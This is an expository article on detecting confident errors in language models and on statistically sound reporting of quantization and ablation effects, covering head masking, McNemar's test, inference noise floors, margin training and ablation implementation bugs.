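Suppose one altered model gives two options 90% and 10%, and another gives them 10% and 90%. Their average prediction is 50/50, with an entropy of 0.69, while each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.33, so the mutual information is 0.37. If both had given 50/50, the entropies would be equal and the mutual information zero. Mutual information therefore measures only disagreement between the altered models, not uncertainty they all share.

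Kim and colleagues chose 40 sets and a 15% chance of masking each head as a compromise. Masking too many heads would break the model, so they wanted at most a quarter of the heads masked in about 95% of the sets. With too few sets, some heads would never be masked. At 15%, the probability that a given head is never masked in 40 sets is 0.85⁴⁰, or 0.15%, and the chance that this happens to any of the 32 heads is below 5%.

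To combine the fragility score with the model's confidence, the researchers kept the half of the answers to which Qwen3-4B had given the highest probability, then discarded the more fragile half of those. For comparison, they discarded the same number using entropy instead of the fragility score. Two of the three tests supply a text that contains the answer, and the third requires the model to recall it.

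| Test | Wrong among confident answers | After discarding fragile answers | After discarding high-entropy answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabiQA (stories about where people and things are) | 16.0% | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| CoQA (conversations about a passage) | 13.6% | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| TriviaQA without documents | 34.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |

When all the BabiQA answers were split at the median of each score, confident but fragile answers were wrong 31% of the time, compared with 10% for confident, stable ones. In one case, the model and most of its altered versions answered "bedroom". A single run of the model would not have shown that a minority of the altered versions gave the right answer, "garden".

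The gain over entropy is promising but rests on few answers. The analysis used 1,000 questions from each of the first two tests, and 250 answers remained after filtering. The error counts for the two methods were 14 and 23 on BabiQA, and 18 and 27 on CoQA. ASMI helped only among answers that were already confident. Adding it to a formula that ranked all the answers by probability and entropy did not improve the ranking. After the researchers removed the part of the ASMI score that those two measures could predict, the remainder detected errors with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.60 in five of six combinations of model and test.

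The score had mixed results against 17 other methods. The best of its three versions matched or beat the strongest of these methods in 8 of 12 combinations of model and context-based test, but beat it significantly in only 3. In the other 4 combinations, it did significantly worse. Choosing the best of three versions also makes the score look somewhat better than it is. The 40 masked runs needed about 16 times the computation of one scoring pass, although on CoQA they still took less time than drawing ten sampled answers for semantic entropy.

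On TriviaQA, the score did no better than the answer's own probability, and usually did worse. Kim and colleagues had predicted this, because the MLP blocks are thought to store much of a model's factual knowledge while attention heads retrieve it. Masking heads disturbs the retrieval whether or not the stored fact is right. Removing the four most influential heads changed 57% of the predictions with the most disagreement, more than on any other test, but this fragility was only weakly related to errors once Kim and colleagues accounted for ordinary confidence.

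They also removed the passages from SQuAD, another test that normally supplies them. Their score trailed the answer's probability by 0.034 with the passage and 0.054 without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They count this as confirmation because only the second gap was statistically significant, but the two gaps are close and their error ranges overlap almost entirely. The comparison between separate tests is better evidence.

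In one combination, Llama-2-7B on BabiQA, masking heads barely changed the output. Disagreement was 0.002 for both right and wrong answers, compared with 0.017 for right answers and 0.045 for wrong ones in Qwen3-8B. A perturbation that changes neither right nor wrong answers cannot distinguish between them.

These results and the post-training results cover different situations, so they don't conflict. Huang and colleagues found confident errors in answers recalled from memory, mostly by post-trained models. Kim and colleagues tested only base models, and their method worked when the answer was in the supplied text. We don't yet know whether it would catch a chat model's confident errors when the model answers from a document, though that is probably the question that matters most to users.

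### Comparing two quantized copies

Many people who run a model on their own computer already have it at more than one precision, so comparing two copies would take less computation than masking heads 40 times. Khan and T scored each answer of the 8-bit copy by the probability that the 6-bit copy gave to the other options. They used half the questions to choose this measure and the 6-bit copy, then tested both choices on the rest.

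| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B, AUROC for errors | Qwen3-1.7B, AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the 8-bit copy | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| Disagreement with the 6-bit copy | 0.684 | 0.766 |
| Confidence measures and disagreement combined | 0.691 | 0.770 |
| Probability the 8-bit copy gives to the other options after they move | 0.732 | 0.809 |

Disagreement between the copies detected errors no better than entropy, which requires no second run. Combining the two measures improved detection slightly in the smaller model, but the gain in the larger one was within the margin of error on these questions.

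The Gaussian rule helps explain why. Under it, the margin alone determines the chance that rounding changes an answer, so disagreement with the rounded copy repeats information already in the margin. The disagreement score had a rank correlation of 0.83 with entropy. Random noise added to the weights was about as informative as rounding of the same strength, so rounding has no special connection with errors. Coarser rounding made disagreement a worse guide to errors. At 3 bits, the copy's answers were close to random guesses and disagreed most with confident answers, so one measure of disagreement was more often high for right answers than for wrong ones.

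Moving the options by one place worked much better, although it changes the input instead of the network and reads about a third more data than the 6-bit run. Its rank correlation with entropy was only 0.47. Among the most confident third of the smaller model's answers, 29.5% were wrong. Moving the options detected those errors with an AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.673 for entropy and 0.658 for the second copy. This is probably because it disrupts the model's preference for a certain letter or position, a common cause of false confidence in multiple-choice tests. Consistent with this explanation, averaging the probabilities over four option orders also raised the smaller model's accuracy from 49.5% to 55.4%. Both models are small, and the study covered only multiple-choice questions.

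### What a user can infer

A user can rank one model's answers to similar questions by risk of error using the margin alone. The ranking is rough, with AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.76 in the two Qwen models. With a sample of questions whose answers are known, the user can also roughly estimate error rates from the margin. The user cannot tell from the margin whether a confident answer depends on one component. A threshold chosen for one model should not be used for another, or for the same model after more training.

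If removing an attention head changes an answer, the answer depended on that head, at least under that method of ablation. If the answer stays the same, the rest of the model was enough to produce it. Neither result alone shows whether the answer was based on good evidence, and the effects of a strong perturbation mostly reflect how badly it damaged the model.

Combining the margin with mild head masking is most useful for deciding which confident answers to check first. When the answer should come from a supplied text, a confident answer that changes under masking is worth checking. When the answer comes from the model's memory, masking adds little information beyond the margin. In both settings, some confident answers that did not change under masking were still wrong (5.6% on BabiQA and 14.7% on TriviaQA). Finding those errors requires something outside the model, such as the source document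 or an independent calculation.

Before relying on a perturbation, a user can test it on a few hundred questions with known answers. The user groups answers with similar margins and, within each group, compares the error rates of the answers that changed and those that didn't. If the rates are about the same, the extra runs don't help on that model and task.

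## Reporting accuracy and ablation results

Questions with known answers can also show whether compressing or ablating a model made it worse, but two accuracy scores are not enough. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the score fell by one question although 88 answers changed. A useful report also includes how many answers change when the model is unaltered, which answers changed after the alteration, and whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain.

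### A procedure for comparing two models

1. Fix the questions, prompts, software, number format, batch size and grading rules. Run the original model and save its answer and logits for every question.
2. Run the original model at least twice more, restarting the software and shuffling the order of the questions. The number of answers that change between these runs is the noise floor.
3. Run the altered model under the same conditions, more than once if the noise floor is above zero.
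4. Sort the questions into bands by the original model's top-two margin. For each band, report the losses, gains and wrong-to-wrong changes, and give the overall accuracy of both models.
5. Test whether the losses exceed the gains by more than chance would explain.
6. Before claiming that the two models are equally accurate, state how large a difference would matter and check that the data rule it out.

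Grading belongs in the first step because it can change measured accuracy more than compression does. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from one unaltered model's solutions, and the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

The table shows how the fourth step might look for 1,000 questions, with invented numbers:

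| Original top-two margin | Questions | Losses | Gains | Wrong to wrong | Changes when the original is rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 100 | 14 | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 to 2 | 250 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Above 2 | 650 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 30 | 12 | 13 | 5 |

Fifty-five answers changed, and accuracy fell by 1.8 points. Most of the changed answers had been near ties, but confident answers account for 8 of the 18 questions lost overall. Those eight are worth examining first, because rerunning the original model changed no answers with margins that large.

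### Testing losses against gains

McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. Here there are 42. If the alteration makes no difference to accuracy on average, each of them is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, as in 42 coin tosses. The expected number of losses is then 21, with a standard deviation of √42 / 2, or 3.24. The actual number, 30, is 2.78 standard deviations higher. The test statistic is the square of that distance, which simplifies to

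(losses − gains)² / (losses + gains) = (30 − 12)² / 42 ≈ 7.7.

This gives a p-value of about 0.005, meaning a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 0.5% of the time. With 28 losses and 27 gains, the statistic is 1/55, or about 0.02, and p is about 0.89. The test then shows no sign of a net change, even though 55 answers changed correctness.

The same net difference can be strong or weak evidence. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) compares a split of 11 to 1 with one of 25 to 15. The difference is 10 in both, but the statistic is 8.3 for the first and 2.5 (p ≈ 0.11) for the second.

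The test has several versions. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses one that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, which gives 6.9 and a p-value of 0.009 for 30 losses and 12 gains. Calculating the p-value exactly from the coin-toss probabilities gives 0.008. The mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, gives 0.005. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, conclude that the exact version is too cautious and that the mid-p and simple versions are better.

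Both models answer the same questions, but their accuracy scores are often mistakenly compared as if they came from different sets. If the original model scored 70%, this mistake gives the difference a standard error of about 2.0 points, so a fall of 1.8 points looks like noise. The correct standard error is about 0.65 points, because the models were both right or both wrong on 958 of the 1,000 questions. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, estimate that the mistake typically makes the uncertainty about 2.2 times too large for compressed models. They also point out that questions the models are unlikely to switch between getting right and wrong add nothing to the test. By keeping mainly the questions likely to switch, they cut one benchmark by almost half.

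A high p-value does not show that two models are equally accurate, since a test on ten questions would rarely find any difference. Singh instead recommends choosing a tolerance in advance and checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. With 28 losses and 27 gains on 1,000 questions, the interval runs from −1.3 to +1.1 points. That supports a claim that accuracy changed by less than 2 points but not a claim of less than 1 point. The number of questions needed for a good chance (80%) of confirming equivalence is roughly

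6.2 × share of questions that change correctness / tolerance²,

assuming the true difference is zero. At 5.5%, that means about 850 questions for a tolerance of 2 points and 3,400 for 1 point.

Published claims rarely meet this standard. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model matched its original, and none had stated a tolerance in advance. None of the sources had released the question-by-question results that readers would need to run McNemar's test on the tasks behind the claim. In 145 of 1,707 public comparisons, the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they had answered different questions correctly.

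### Measuring the noise floor

Kübler and colleagues object to flip counts, the measure that Dutta and colleagues proposed, because rounding can also flip answers when nobody has changed the model. In bf16, the representable numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart. If a processor rounds after each step, 256 + 1 gives 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. The order of additions depends partly on how many requests the software processes together, so other people's requests can slightly change a question's logits.

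Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured how often this matters. They ran two of Cloudflare's decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options, on 2,400 questions. They used two common programs for running models, vLLM and llama.cpp, and a standard reference program. The table counts every change of the top option, including changes from one wrong option to another.

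| What differed between the two runs | Changed answers, 9B model | Changed answers, 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 16-bit model | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, 8-bit copy | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 4-bit copy | 20 | 22 |
| Reference program replaced by llama.cpp or vLLM | 6–8 | 13–16 |
| Batch size of 1 or 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Low-level routine for one kind of layer | 10 | 14 |
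| Rounding to 8 bits (two methods) | 21–51 | 25–39 |
| Rounding to 4 bits (two methods) | 139 | 84–136 |

The 4-bit effects are well above all the noise floors. But restarting the 4-bit vLLM copies alone changed about 20 answers, roughly a seventh as many as rounding with that method did. The noise floor also differed between copies of the same model, so each altered copy needs its own reruns.

On a larger set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit method changed 1,000 of the 27B model's answers, including 436 from right to wrong and 430 from wrong to right. The other changed 1,502, including 762 from right to wrong and 560 from wrong to right. McNemar's statistic is 0.04 for the first method and 31 for the second, so only the second clearly lowered accuracy.

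Most of the changes occurred on near ties. In the 9B model, the top option had a probability below 70% on 16.3% of the questions, and those questions accounted for 86% to 100% of the changes, depending on the rounding method. Even the more damaging 4-bit method changed only 11 of the 18,125 answers to which the reference run had given a probability of at least 90%.

Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, tested whether options that make a model faster also change its answers. Seven of these options should leave the text unchanged if arithmetic is exact. They include reusing stored computation for text that several prompts share, and having a small model draft tokens for the large one to check. Rane ran Qwen3 4B Instruct on 3,380 questions in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, always choosing the most likely token.

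| What differed between the two runs | Texts that differed | Answers that changed correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Restart only | 24.6% | 1.38% |
| Order of the questions | 29.0% | 1.72% |
| One of the seven exact options | 28.5–31.0% | 1.47–1.78% |
| 8-bit storage of attention data for earlier tokens | 54.2% | 3.36% |
| 8-bit weights | 55.4% | 3.38% |

Three of the seven options changed significantly more answers than a restart did, but so did shuffling the questions, and none of the options changed significantly more answers than shuffling. Exceeding the restart level is therefore not enough to show a fault in those options. A noise floor for a busy server should include reordered requests, because real requests don't arrive in a fixed order.

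Using 8-bit attention data made a real difference that could not be seen from accuracy alone. Compared with one run of the original, 63 answers changed from wrong to right and 61 from right to wrong (McNemar's test, p = 0.93).

Rane then repeated the experiment with routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch. All seven options reproduced the original text on every question, while the 8-bit attention data still changed whether the answer was correct on 3.91% of questions. Because the noise floor was then zero, one run of each model is enough to attribute every change to the alteration. The routines slowed the unaltered model by about 4%.

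Without such routines, a single rerun can give a badly wrong estimate of the floor. Pairs of Rane's three restarts disagreed on between 25 and 62 questions. When he used the pair that disagreed least as the floor, his test rejected the third restart, even though the model was unaltered. Blagojevich and Sunderland had a similar problem with the 27B model's 4-bit copy, where three restarts differed on 4, 22 and 22 questions.

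Testing only one text length can also make it look as if batching has no effect. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared single runs of a small Qwen model with batched runs. Batches of 8 and 16 shifted about 54% of the margins when the texts were 384 tokens long, but no batch size they tried shifted any margin at 512 tokens.

### When the model samples its answers

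Commercial models often choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so two runs can differ even without rounding error. The experimenter has to ask each question many times and compare the shares of right answers. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, the shares from two sets of 20 attempts will differ by about 13 percentage points on average, even if nothing has changed. Averaging these absolute differences over many questions therefore makes an unaltered model look unstable.

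Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, estimated this error by resampling each model's ordinary answers, then subtracted it. They put 10,000 tokens of nonsense words before each question, so they were changing the input rather than the model's components. Mistral-Large-3's overall accuracy on a difficult science test fell by only 3.0 points, but its accuracy on individual questions changed by 11.3 points on average after the correction. On the worst-affected tenth of questions, accuracy fell by 53.2 points.

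Accuracy tended to change more on questions where a model was uncertain. This correlation was strong when uncertainty and change were measured on the same attempts, but it fell to 0.21 when Zhang and colleagues used separate attempts. Uncertainty was nearly unrelated to whether accuracy rose or fell. The affected questions also differed between models, so a list of fragile questions made with one model would be of little use for another.

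### How one token changes a long answer

A model generates each token of a solution from the tokens before it, so a rounding error that changes one token also changes the input for every later token. In one of Rane's examples, all three restarts of the original solved a word problem correctly, with the answer 26. With one of the exact options switched on, the solution was the same for the first 46% of its characters, then included one extra word in a restated sentence and ended with the answer 13.

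The margin rule applies only to the first changed token. After that, the two runs have different inputs, so the original margins no longer predict the new run's tokens. Even a large margin on the final number doesn't guarantee the same answer, because the new run may never reach a sentence like the one that contained it.

Du and colleagues compared TinyLlama's solutions to 100 mathematics problems in two 16-bit formats and examined the first token that differed. The solutions to 59 problems differed, and in 30 of those, the top two tokens were exactly tied at that point. At comparable steps in solutions that stayed the same, the median margin was 5.9. When they ran both versions in 32-bit arithmetic, all the solutions matched.

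They also recomputed only the final logits in 32-bit arithmetic wherever the margin was below 0.001. This raised the share of identical solutions from 41% to 63%. Recomputing them at every step gave 60%, since it also changed logits at steps where the two formats had agreed.

Most changes in wording don't change whether an answer is correct. Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical programs in the two formats for only 26.2% of problems, but the programs gave the same test result on 97.6%. In Rane's data, reordering the questions changed 29.0% of texts and the correctness of 1.72% of answers, so about 6% of changed texts changed correctness. The rate is also about 6% in the 8-bit attention data. Across all five tests, 8-bit storage therefore changed the correctness of twice as many answers as reordering did, mainly because it changed nearly twice as many texts.

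Rounding errors are more likely to change longer answers. If each token has a 0.1% chance of changing, an answer of 100 tokens has about a 10% chance of containing a change, and one of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance. With the exact options, 4.5% to 6.5% of the answers to Rane's competition mathematics problems switched between correct and incorrect, compared with at most 0.4% of the answers to general-knowledge questions, which were much shorter.

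For each answer, Rane took the 10th percentile of its token margins. This value predicted which answers the exact options would change with an AUROC of 0.89, and the tenth of questions with the lowest values contained 70% of the changes. But answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.88, and answers with small margins tended to be long (the correlation between the margin and the logarithm of length was −0.76), probably because difficult problems need more steps and also contain more uncertain ones. It is therefore hard to tell how much the margin itself predicts. Comparing margins among answers of similar length would show whether they improve the prediction.

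The difference between answer length and logit margin as predictors matters more for understanding flips than for practical use. A developer who wants to know which answers to recheck can use length, which doesn't require access to logits. Single-token answers all have the same length, though, so only the margin can help with those.

### Training for larger margins

If near ties cause the changes, a developer might train the model to have fewer of them. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty did this by adding a penalty to ordinary training:

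penalty = max(0, target − top-two margin).

With a target of 1.5, a token with a margin of 1.0 receives a penalty of 0.5, and a token with a margin of 2.0 receives none. They set the target to twice the 99.9th percentile of the measured batch effects. Their reason for doubling it, that the top token can fall while the runner-up rises, is doubtful because the shifts they measured in the gap already included both changes. But of the targets they tried, this one removed the most near ties for a given loss in the quality of the model's predictions.

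They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on school mathematics with and without the penalty, then compared single runs with batches of 32:

| | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Token choices that changed | 197 | 128 |
| Solutions that differed | 53.8% | 38.1% |
| Accuracy | 35.9% | 33.1% |
| Median margin of the tokens that changed | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Token changes fell by 35%, but accuracy also fell by 2.9 points (McNemar's test, p = 0.023). The penalty pushes the model further toward whichever token it already ranks highest, whether or not that token is right. Larger targets reduce accuracy more.

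The remaining near ties were as easy to flip as before, because training did not change the rounding errors. The benefit did not extend to programming problems, where slightly more answers differed after training. All the training experiments used models of about half a billion parameters or fewer, so the size of the trade-off in larger models is unknown.

### Accuracy near 0% and 100%

Ablation studies often measure accuracy on a narrow task that the model either always or never solves, so accuracy may not show an ablation's effect. Even severe damage can't lower accuracy that is already 0%. When accuracy is 100%, ablating a component can lower the margin on every question without changing any answers.

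*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) shows both problems in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. In the copying task, the model read four words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. It was right 99.5% of the time. In the other task, it had to add two small numbers and was never right.

Huang measured the log-probability of the right answer, which can change even when accuracy stays the same. On the copying task it averaged −0.83, a typical probability of 44%. Huang removed one head at a time on half of the questions, chose the five heads with the largest effects, and tested them on the other half. On that second half, removing one of the five lowered the log-probability by 0.41 on average, which takes the typical probability from 44% to about 29%. Removing matched random heads lowered the log-probability by only 0.03 to 0.05.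 The right word still ranks first at 29% if no other word has a higher probability.

Removing the same heads also lowered the log-probability of the right sums by about 0.27 on average. Accuracy at addition could not fall further, so someone looking only at accuracy could have concluded that the heads mattered for copying but not for arithmetic. The log-probabilities suggest that much of the effect was general damage. The heads' extra effect on copying was not significantly larger than that of random heads (p = 0.078), and it shrank when Huang repeated the experiment with more questions (p = 0.274). In the smaller DistilGPT2, the extra effect was significant.

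Zhang and colleagues note the same problem with measures of instability. GPT-4.1's accuracy on a very hard exam moved by only 1.0 point per question on average, but the model answered only 3.8% of the questions correctly, so its accuracy could not have fallen much.

### Choosing between margins and log-probabilities

Log-probability works for answers of several tokens, because one can add up the values for each token. But it doesn't show how close the answer is to changing. Suppose a right word has 44% and its strongest rival has 5%, which is a signed margin of 2.2. The table shows two ways in which the right word could fall to 29%:

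| | Right word | Strongest rival | Log-probability of the right word | Signed margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 44% | 5% | −0.82 | 2.2 |
| Probability spreads over many words | 29% | 3.3% | −1.24 | 2.2 |
| Probability moves to the rival | 29% | 20% | −1.24 | 0.4 |

The log-probability falls by the same amount in both cases, but only the second brings the answer close to changing. The signed margin is therefore more useful for multiple-choice questions and other single-token answers. Reporting both the margin and the log-probability would distinguish a component that supports the right answer over its rivals from one that keeps the model from producing unrelated words.

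Neither measure replaces accuracy, because the average logit lead can shrink a lot while accuracy hardly changes, as in Xu's ablations. A reader who saw only the logits would then overestimate the practical effect.

### Checking that the code removes the intended head

Huang's most serious finding is an error in how researchers implement ablations. GPT-2 small places the outputs of a layer's 12 heads side by side in one list of 768 numbers, 64 for each head. A matrix then mixes the whole list into a 768-number update to the residual stream. To remove the first head, the code must set the first 64 numbers to zero before the mixing. After the mixing, the first 64 numbers contain contributions from all 12 heads, so zeroing them removes a small part of every head's output and leaves most of the first head's output in place.

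Huang found the second version in existing code and compared it with the correct one. Across the 144 heads, the effects from the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common. In DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again had no overlap. Because one of the methods was a programming error, these results don't show that two valid kinds of ablation would disagree this much.

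The error is easy to miss because the faulty code runs normally and also changes the logits. Huang's tests check the numbers that enter the mixing matrix. The chosen head's 64 numbers should be zero and all the others unchanged, and the original output should return exactly once the ablation is switched off. An ablation report should state where in the layer the code intervenes and what value it puts there. (Huang used zero ablation throughout and did not check whether mean ablation would pick the same heads.)

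### Where reported margins can mislead

An ablation that shrinks every logit by the same factor changes no answers, but it raises the average signed margin of the wrong ones. The ablation would therefore look like an improvement in a report that covered only the wrong answers.

For a long answer, the result depends on which token's margin the experimenter reports. In Rane's data, the smallest margin predicted changes with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.89 for the 10th percentile of the token margins, even though one changed token is enough to change the answer. The smallest margin was exactly zero for 38% of the answers because vLLM returned the values in a coarse 16-bit format. Reports should therefore give the number format of the logits as well as the rule for choosing the token.

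The model's top token may also be outside the set of options that a reported margin compares, as it was on many of Xu's OLMoE prompts. Experimenters can check for this by reporting how often the overall top token is one of the listed options, before and after the ablation.
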